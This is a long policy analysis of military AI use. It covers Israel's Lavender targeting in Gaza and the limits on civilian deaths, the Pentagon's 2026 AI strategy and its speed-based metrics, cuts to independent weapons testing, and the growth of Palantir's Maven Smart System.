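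The IDF's procedures also require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and they forbid strikes on whole categories of people without such an assessment. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF added that commanders must judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft computers also allowed pilots to drop unguided bombs accurately. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

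The IDF blames much of the danger to civilians on Hamas, which places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. The officers who spoke to +972 largely agreed that Hamas does this, but said there had been no military activity in most of the homes they bombed to kill junior militants. The IDF acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, in what it called an unprecedented conflict, but maintained that they had remained lawful. It also said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

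Much of this reply is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), in which legal scholars compare the two versions, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The IDF also told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but this denial is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a colonel in charge of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, described a system that did something very similar. It learned the features of known Hamas members and rated other Palestinians by their resemblance to them, with officers setting the threshold. He added that people made the final decisions. The IDF's denial and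 the colonel's account could both be true if the army had since stopped using that system.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems. The IDF could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its analysts rejected people Lavender had flagged.

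### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials long disputed the ministry's figures but reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000. The ministry's count doesn't separate fighters from civilians and includes people killed in ground fighting, so it can't show how many deaths involved either system. Ben Daniel also cites a UN satellite analysis from July 2025, which found damage to about 78% of structures in Gaza.

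The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 soldiers for it, most of them intelligence officers, and concluded that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. A UN commission and major human rights groups have called the campaign in Gaza a genocide, an accusation Israel rejects. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that armies estimate collateral damage in order to limit it, so such estimates don't prove an intention to kill civilians. This is correct, and the article sensibly locates the real dispute in how high the limits were and how reliable the estimates were. But even if the estimates were meant to limit harm, an officer who approves a strike knowing that a family is at home has made a choice about their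 lives.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

There is less evidence about commercial suppliers. All Israel News reports that reservists who work for Google, Microsoft and Meta help build AI tools at a Unit 8200 centre called the Studio. This shows that skills move between the companies and the army, but not that the companies sold either system. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The decision suggests that a supplier can object more effectively than a junior officer, although it came nearly two years into the war.

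### Software, limits and the demand for volume

Early in the 2023 war, Israel struck almost four times as many targets per day as in the 2014 war, and deaths per target were nearly twice as high. A UN inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in 2014, or about 0.4 for every target struck. By 11 November 2023 the death toll was 11,078, or about 0.7 per target. These ratios are approximate because both wars included ground fighting and many bodies were still under rubble in 2023.

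Software was not the only cause of the fourfold rise. In the first five days, half the targets were what the army called power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings. Officers could also draw on a stock of researched targets before they needed new ones. The higher limits on civilian deaths added strikes by making thousands of family homes eligible.

The limits on civilian deaths mattered more than Lavender's errors, as one officer's example shows. He described a house with one militant and ten other people. If the air force bombed 100 such houses and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With perfect identification, the air force would skip ten houses and still kill 900 civilians. With a limit of five and an accurate count of the residents, it would bomb none of the houses, though the 90 militants would survive until it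 could attack them elsewhere. B. recalled that when the limit briefly fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because they could not strike when the whole family was home.

The checks weakened because officers were under pressure to produce more targets. B. remembered superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people scored above the cutoff, his unit lowered it, so more people counted as militants. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Five officers told Kingsley that the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day.

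Ben Daniel argues that Israel couldn't have killed on this scale without AI. That is plausible for the attacks on junior militants in their homes, since analysts couldn't have found tens of thousands of them by hand. It is less convincing for the campaign as a whole, because an air force can destroy a city without a target list, and Netanyahu's reported demand to bring down buildings didn't depend on one.

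The commanders' limits therefore explain more of the civilian deaths than the software does, and the demand for targets made both more dangerous. Later changes support this conclusion. On 5 November 2023 the army halved the limit for most strikes on low-ranking militants, and by late January officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians. The army was also trying to save ammunition, and its use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in the autumn to fewer than 2,500 between February and May 2024, although the software was still available.

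## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the cuts to independent testing

Israeli analysts who proposed targets in Gaza knew that their superiors counted the proposals. In January 2026 the Pentagon chose measures for its own AI work, most of which track how fast a project fields software, how recent its models are and how much people use them. Seven months earlier it had cut the civilian posts in its independent testing office by three-quarters. As a result, a programme manager can now show more easily that a planning tool is new and heavily used than that its advice is sound.

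### The rules in the memorandum

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued the strategy, a six-page memorandum from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". Seven projects, each under a single leader, are to set the pace. One is Ender's Foundry, the simulation project. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth therefore wrote these rules partly for war-planning software.

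He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy software and to report the figures to his deputy monthly. Every service, regional command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the first seven. The AI office ranks those by speed and impact.

New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and this is "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The AI office must also devise measures of usage and "mission impact". Hegseth wants the Pentagon to rely mainly on these measures when it decides which tools to give more money and which to drop. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI are referred to the Pentagon's cost-assessment director, who can recommend changing their funding.

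A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. That wording is central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### What the rules reward

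| Rule | What it rewards | How an office could comply without better plans |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures on deployment speed | Early fielding | Release a thin version and count it as deployed |
| New models within 30 days | Quick replacement | Reuse the last model's test results |
| Funding follows usage and mission impact | Heavy use | Order staff to log in |
| Budget review of exercises without AI | AI in every exercise | Add a chatbot to an old exercise |
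| Waivers of non-statutory requirements | Asking for a waiver | Skip a test the tool might fail |
| "Any lawful use" contracts | Suppliers that set no limits | Choose the least restrictive supplier, however good its model |

The last column lists temptations, and no public evidence shows how often anyone has given in to them. Each rule also has a sensible purpose. For example, the Pentagon has bought a lot of software that nobody wants, and usage figures reveal it.

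Heavy use of a system can give a misleading impression of its value. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives an example from his time as an Army aviation officer. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. Units going to war began to leave their Shadows behind because they had better aircraft for the job. Yet in 2021 the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the Shadow in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. A count of his squadron's flying hours could have made the Shadow look like a success.

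"Mission impact" could be a better measure, depending on how the AI office defines it. The Pentagon would learn a lot from a definition that included mistaken strikes or plans that commanders rejected, but these are much harder to count than hours saved or targets processed.

Hegseth also writes that officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what people want it to do. Hegseth doesn't define the word and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, although the sentence comes in a passage about how fast the department adopts AI. If he meant the researchers' sense, he is applying the same judgement to software that handles office paperwork and software that drafts campaign plans, and it is unlikely to be right for both.

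None of the required measures explicitly covers error rates, civilian harm or retaliation. The memorandum mentions civilians only as Pentagon employees, and it uses "escalate" only to mean passing a problem to a superior. The omission matters most for Project Grant, another of the seven, through which Hegseth wants to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". A planner who pressures a rival needs to estimate how the rival will retaliate. Classified annexes cover some further initiatives, and the Pentagon's ordinary rules on targeting still apply. But the strategy fails the first test of adequate weight, because the published measures that rank the projects don't include expected harm.

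### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop all work that the law didn't require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and Hegseth allowed it to keep 30. He expected to save $300 million a year. Military Times adds that he gave the office seven days to end its contractor support.

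The office has since won back some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks them down by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these units | 89 | 30 | 45 |

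The breakdown accounts for only 89 of the original 126 posts. Some of the other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, one covering networked, space and missile defence systems and the other covering strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Breaking Defense reports instead that the list stood at 173 in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90 programmes. GAO's yearly figures fit the first account better, since the fall from 265 to 173 is a drop of 92, close to the 90 reported removals. In either case, the cuts explain only part of the change. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

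By GAO's yearly figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8, even after staffing partly recovered. The office's action officers, who each assess particular programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The officers thought these problems made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

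The testers also lost rank. The office's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a service that its favourite programme wasn't ready. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those posts, and the office gave the deputies' duties to action officers on top of their own work. Its current director is trying to create more senior positions for them.

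### What independent testers can find

Suppliers mostly test whether a product meets its specification, and users see how it performs in their own work. An independent tester can choose conditions that the supplier would avoid and the user hasn't met yet. According to Steckler, the Pentagon bought the Switchblade, a small exploding drone, after only limited tests. It performed poorly in Ukraine because it wasn't ready for Russian jamming. A trial with heavy jamming could have revealed this before soldiers depended on the drone.

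Planning software needs a different kind of trial. Testers could plant false reports in the data and see whether the staff notice that these have changed the software's ranking of options. They could give the same problem to a staff without the software, or check the software's estimates of civilian deaths against past strikes with known results. A supplier can rarely run such trials, because it lacks the secret data and can't order a tired headquarters staff to take part. Users have the data and the people, but they can't easily judge an option that the software never showed them.

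Testing can also miss problems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Patriot had already undergone decades of testing. The batteries ran largely on automatic, and their crews had learned to trust them. A later inquiry found that when the system's assumptions failed, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. A good trial therefore has to test the crew and the machine together.

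Users can also be good testers. The most recent public comparison between human analysts and Maven dates from 2024 and comes from a Maven user, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon otherwise relies on suppliers' benchmarks and has no independent way to check whether Maven has improved since then.

### Whether the office covered planning software

The testing office was organized around weapons, and its remaining units divide the work by air, sea, land, space and cyber. None of them focuses on decision-support software. The two abolished directorates, which were responsible for networked systems and emerging technologies, seem the best fit for testing it.

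Many new systems also bypass the office because of how the Pentagon buys them. The law requires operational testing for major programmes, but the Pentagon can use a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which lies outside the office's formal mandate. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Some of its staff fear that the services will choose the faster route to avoid tests. AI planning tools can start under even lighter requirements, as Thunderforge did with a prototype contract.

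Kane and Chaudhry add that the office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. They conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the necessary scale. So the 2025 cuts removed people and units the Pentagon could have used to build a check on AI planning tools, but they probably didn't remove a working one.

The testing workload is growing. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a model every three months, there would be 32 new models a year, or about one every 11 days. With 30 days to evaluate each model, two or three evaluations would be under way at any time.

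Thirty days can be enough for automated tests prepared in advance. An office could run a set of questions like the CSIS and Scale AI nuclear benchmark on each new release to check whether the model's answers had changed. But 30 days is very little time to train a planning staff on a new model and watch them use it in several exercises to see whether officers catch its mistakes.

### The Pentagon's responsible AI staff

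The AI office's Responsible AI Division handles safety and trust. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the Pentagon created its responsible AI policy partly to speed up adoption, on the theory that people use what they trust. In his January strategy, Hegseth added that responsible AI means using models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

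EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO also found that the council coordinating this work across the Pentagon didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were still unfinished. GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. Four said none of the system's requirements matched the responsible AI principles, and four said they hadn't identified any operational risks. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output after deployment.

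GAO points out that ten systems out of at least 378 can't represent the whole department. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps. In it, Hegseth told officials to speed up when many of the checks were already incomplete. The Pentagon has agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, though officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the division was being reorganised.

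### The case for speed

Advocates of faster adoption can point to a long record of delay. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, as Steckler recounts. In 2006, an aviation brigade in Iraq paired Apaches with drones, and its commander put the success rate at up to 95%, compared with 80% for either type alone. The Army then treated drones as accessories for helicopter pilots for most of two decades. In 2023, the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator initiative, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

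Software is also delayed, because approval to run a program on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A model delayed that long is several versions out of date before anyone uses it. They say many such barriers should have been removed long ago, even though Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group worried about AI risks.

Steckler argues that in a war for national survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. He cites a CSIS finding that AI navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army that spent another year testing the navigation would have lost drones, and probably soldiers, in the meantime. Planning software could also save civilians, for instance by keeping no-strike lists current.

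Hegseth made a similar argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is to take more chances on new systems so that troops aren't in danger for lack of them. This makes sense if the added risk is mainly financial. But when the Pentagon skips a test that would have found a dangerous fault, the fault turns up in an operation, and operational risk rises.

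Another argument is that soldiers in the field find problems faster than testers on a range. Ukrainian units try out cheap drones in combat, and makers update them quickly. In the United States, the small firm SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for an attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Staged tests can take years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after its contract but wasn't cleared for operations until six years later. Accidents still grounded the fleet in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up.

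Militaries learn quickly from field use when results come soon and are easy to see. A drone pilot knows within minutes whether the drone hit, but planners who choose one course of action never find out how the others would have gone. Wars seldom give planners many chances to learn what makes an enemy escalate, and armies often don't count the civilians they have killed. Israeli reviews in Gaza rarely counted them. The argument for learning from field use is therefore strong for drones and scheduling but weak for consequence assessment.

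Steckler wants the Pentagon to take more risks, but he thinks testing should be "modernized, not eliminated". He recommends matching the testing to the system, with years of trials for a new fighter and quick field tests for a disposable drone. He warns that deep cuts to the testing staff could endanger soldiers and slow adoption, because people won't use systems they don't trust.

### When another month of testing is worth it

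A simple calculation shows why one rule can't suit every system. Suppose that each month of earlier use saves s lives. There is a probability p that the software has a serious fault, which would kill L people, and a month of testing finds such a fault with probability q. The month is worth waiting for if

p × q × L > s.

Let p be 10% and q be 50%, and let every tool save two lives a month. All these numbers are invented.

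| Tool and deaths counted | Deaths if the fault occurs (L) | Expected deaths the test prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition planner, everyone | 5 | 0.25 | Field now |
| Target recommender, everyone | 100 | 5 | Test first |
| Target recommender, own troops only | 10 | 0.5 | Field now |

Hegseth's rule is right for the ammunition planner, because a month of testing would lead to more deaths than it prevented. For the target recommender, the answer depends on whose deaths are counted. In the last row, 90 of the 100 possible victims are foreign civilians, and an official who leaves them out will reasonably conclude from his own figures that testing isn't worth the delay. Counting civilians doesn't always favour waiting, since a tool that keeps no-strike lists up to date would have a higher s.

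### What the strategy has delivered

Hegseth gave the seven projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold their first demonstrations with users. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Such delays are common in defence programmes, and a late demonstration doesn't prove that a project is failing. US forces also used AI extensively against Iran in the spring, which shows that they could move fast with a system they already had. By November the results were mixed, and Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some hadn't lived up to the hype.

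Kane and Chaudhry blame delays more on a lack of capacity than on an excess of rules. The Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, and getting a new one a security clearance takes most of a year. Accrediting its own computing centres can take 6 to 18 months. It often can't train models on data from its own operations because its contracts didn't secure the rights. The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules, but that doesn't fix the shortage of engineers. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, cutting testers did little to remove the main causes of delay, and it may have added another, because commanders hesitate to rely on a tool that nobody has checked.

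They would speed up the security approvals but keep a separate test of whether a model does what its supplier claims. The two checks differ, since a model can be safe for the network it runs on and still pick the wrong building. This division is sensible because it would give the Pentagon much of the speed it wants without requiring it to trust suppliers' own results.

### Weaker brakes than in civilian life?

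A hospital or carmaker that buys faulty AI may face lawsuits, regulators, higher insurance premiums and lost customers. The people most at risk from faulty war-planning software can seldom impose such consequences. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime. Steckler compares military systems with Waymo's driverless taxis, which stay on roads the company has already validated and can get help from human operators. He thinks the taxis may face stricter safety requirements than military systems do, although a war zone is less predictable than a city street.

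Armed forces also face constraints that companies don't. The law of armed conflict binds them, military lawyers review strikes, and Congress controls their funding. Soldiers may also refuse to use a tool they distrust. This last constraint works best when a fault endangers the soldiers themselves, as when a drone turns back towards its crew, because they will soon notice it. Planners may never notice that their software undercounts the families in a building.

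The Pentagon has weakened several of its own checks at about the same time. It has cut both its independent testing staff and the staff who work on civilian harm, and "any lawful use" contracts remove limits that a supplier might have set. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in leaving such decisions to private companies, but they are alarmed that the Pentagon now prefers suppliers with fewer restrictions when it can't verify what any of them deliver.

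The Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements set by statute, but it could apparently waive the reviews required by Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, because the directive is Pentagon policy. This makes the Senate committee's plan to write the review process into law more important, since the board could not then waive it. The argument that checks on military AI are weakening describes the direction of Pentagon policy well, but it understates how much Congress could still require.

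### Congress's response, and a new name for the AI office

Congress wants the Pentagon to move faster on military AI and to check it more. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, it authorised a testing "sandbox" (a protected environment for trials), a team from several offices to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable. The deadlines for all three had passed by August 2026, and Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon hadn't set up any of them. The testing office was also required to report to Congress on how the cuts had affected its work, but as of May it hadn't done so.

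Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to put safety and legal safeguards into the fiscal 2027 act. But the Senate Appropriations Committee is also impatient with delay. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complains of "the lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology.

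The Pentagon has reorganised and renamed its AI office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes an August 2025 order that made the office's head report to the under secretary for research instead of directly to the deputy defence secretary. The order's stated purpose was to drive AI adoption. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the office. Its acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), calling the change an opportunity "to move much more quickly".

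The Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Researchers normally reserve that term for systems that far exceed human abilities, and some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The new name changes no regulation, and existing programmes continue.

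The office's new website matters more for oversight. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that it lists only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, while earlier versions also named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to describe the remaining senior posts or confirm who runs Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several of the posts were empty. Soldiers and suppliers can presumably still find out whom to call, but the public and many outside experts will now find it harder to learn who is responsible for a given system.

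In June, GAO put three main questions to Congress: whether the law should explicitly give the testing office oversight of fast-track programmes, whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing and senior posts, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the office's deputy directors, on a repository for test data and on an alternative testing route for certain programmes. The first two address matters GAO raised. More senior deputies would restore some of the testers' standing with the services, though the office would still need people who know how to test a language model.

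## The Maven Smart System and the companies behind it

Pete Hegseth's 2026 strategy favours AI tools that people use heavily, and the Maven Smart System is among the most heavily used at the Pentagon. The data company Palantir built it for targeting and planning, and officials say it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Palantir and the companies whose AI models run inside Maven profit when its use spreads. One of them, Anthropic, tried to limit what the military could do with its model, and the Pentagon cut the company off.

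### From drone video to a planning system

In 2017 drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon assigned a team of about 45 people to automate the search. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how this pilot, Project Maven, brought in Palantir, Google and other companies to write software that picked out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. The study comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank and advocacy group. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the project, and Google let its contract expire, but Palantir stayed on the project.

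The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the test didn't go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. Operators and software engineers had developed it together. By then Maven took in much more than video, including phone locations, social media posts, and data from radar and infrared sensors. US forces have used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

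The name Maven covers two related efforts. One is the imagery work that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, took over in 2023. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's broader platform. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a programme of record, with its own continuing budget line, by the end of September. According to heise online's *Palantir*, he also gave officials 30 days to move responsibility for Maven from the intelligence agency to the Pentagon's AI office.

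| Date | Contract or status | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pilot project | – |
| 2024 | $480 million contract | – |
| 2025 | Contract raised by $750 million | 20,000 |
| January 2026 | Licences reach every major US command | about 50,000 |
| March 2026 | Order to become a programme of record | – |
| September 2026 | Deadline for that order | over 100,000 |

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the last two user figures to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference. The 2025 figure counts "active" users, so the growth may not be quite as steep as it looks. Toh and Ayoub put planned spending at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the 2024 budget. In 2025 the Army merged its 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which covers Maven licences and much else. NATO has used its own version since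 2025.

### What a planner gets

A planner looking for missile launchers along a coast can use Maven to see satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and the positions of friendly units on one map. Image recognition marks objects that look like launchers, and the planner adds them to a shared target list. A language model searches libraries of intelligence reports and drafts a summary or several possible courses of action. Officers who can't program can build their own small applications, or AI agents that carry out routine tasks. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

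The best-known evidence for Maven is that 20 people at XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. Networks, sensors and weapons also improved over those 19 years, so Maven can't account for all of the saving, though even a tenth of it would be impressive. The comparison also measures only labour and doesn't show whether the 20 people made fewer mistakes.

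At the Iran campaign's pace of about 342 targets a day, a team of 20 working 12-hour shifts would have 42 minutes of one person's time for each target, and a team of 2,000 would have 70 hours. The campaign's actual staff was surely larger than 20, and much of the old labour was probably clerical. But some of it must have been checking, and the headline figure doesn't show how much of that checking the corps kept.

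Palantir responds to such worries by saying that its software doesn't make lethal decisions, because people choose and authorise the targets. The Pentagon likewise emphasises that humans stay in control. Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes, and that each can catch the other's. That is plausible when the person has time to look, but the Israeli officer who formally decided on Lavender's suggestions spent about 20 seconds on each, which left little time to catch mistakes.

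### What the Iran figures measure

Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* gives the Pentagon's usage figures for the 38-day air war. Unclassified use of Maven rose by 38% from one month to the next, and classified use by 89%. Peak daily use rose by 4,425%, at one point reaching about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes and generates.

A rise of 4,425% means roughly 45 times as many tokens, so the earlier peak was about 440 million a day. The number of users only doubled between January and September, so most of the increase must have come from each user, or each user's software, processing far more text.

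AI agents can do this very quickly. Suppose an officer has an agent monitor 500 intelligence reports of 2,000 tokens each, and it rereads all of them every ten minutes. It would process 144 million tokens a day. About 140 such agents would account for the whole 20 billion, even if nobody read their summaries.

Token counts are a good measure of how much computing power Maven needs, so officials can use them to argue for more. At the same conference where he praised the troops' appetite for AI, Stanley said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand. The Pentagon is asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. An office making that request has no reason to discourage wasteful use.

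User numbers can mislead too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who won't let staff bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, and wanted staff to learn a new skill, but a similar rule for Maven would inflate its user numbers.

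The number of targets struck, 13,000, is closer to a measure of military results, but it still measures activity. It doesn't show how many of the targets Maven found, how many of them US forces would have struck without Maven, or whether hitting them weakened Iran. The strike that killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab could count the same as one that destroyed a missile launcher.

The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the war. Without revealing any single target, it could publish more useful figures, such as how many of Maven's suggestions analysts rejected and how often later evidence showed that they had wrongly accepted one. Toh and Ayoub list civilian impact among the subjects such systems are meant to advise on, so Maven may well estimate it, but the public figures don't show how good the estimates are or whether they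 changed any plans.

Stanley has said his office tests its algorithms diligently. In March he also described field experiments that start with success rates of about 80% and improve through "very aggressive" feedback from soldiers. That approach suits software that files reports, but a target-finding tool that was right 80% of the time would make 2,600 errors in 13,000 suggestions, and soldiers can only give feedback on the errors they notice.

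### What Palantir gains when Maven spreads

Palantir earned $15 million from defence contracts in 2011 and $903 million in fiscal 2025, by Toh and Ayoub's count. Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. Yet Palantir's market value in February 2026 was $324 billion, more than that of four of the five biggest traditional defence contractors. Palantir has many customers outside defence, but a valuation that high depends on rapid growth, and every command that adopts Maven contributes to that growth.

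Wider use also makes Maven harder to replace. A headquarters that left would have to move its data, retrain its staff, rebuild the applications its officers had made, and replace the older systems it had given up. Some other military suppliers, such as the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key components. Headquarters that share one system are less likely to work from conflicting target lists, but a commander who is unhappy with Maven has few alternatives.

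The Pentagon has trouble judging whether it pays a fair price for Maven. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors to hand over certified cost data when there is too little competition to hold prices down. Congress exempted commercial products, on the theory that other buyers keep their prices in check, and the Pentagon has treated Maven licences as commercial. Palantir sells similar software to companies that manage supply chains, but they don't need it to handle secret intelligence or targets, so the prices they pay are a poor guide.

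Toh and Ayoub point to other firms that profited from the exemption, such as Honeywell, which doubled the price of a helicopter engine after it became a commercial item. They don't show that Palantir has overcharged. The Pentagon answers that the cost rules slow down contracts and that competition will control prices. Some critics of the rules add that the paperwork keeps new companies out. These arguments are reasonable for a market with several sellers, but less persuasive for a system that has already replaced its alternatives.

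Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million, but Palantir spent about 30 times as much relative to its defence revenue, though some of Palantir's lobbying concerned other business. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, belongs to a group of AI investors and companies that funds campaigns against candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI.

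People also move between the companies and the Pentagon. Michael Obadal, a former director at the weapons maker Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025, which made him responsible for what the Army buys. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions that affect the company. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, became a part-time lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, along with executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. They advise the Army on its AI strategy, and the Army says they won't be involved in its contracts.

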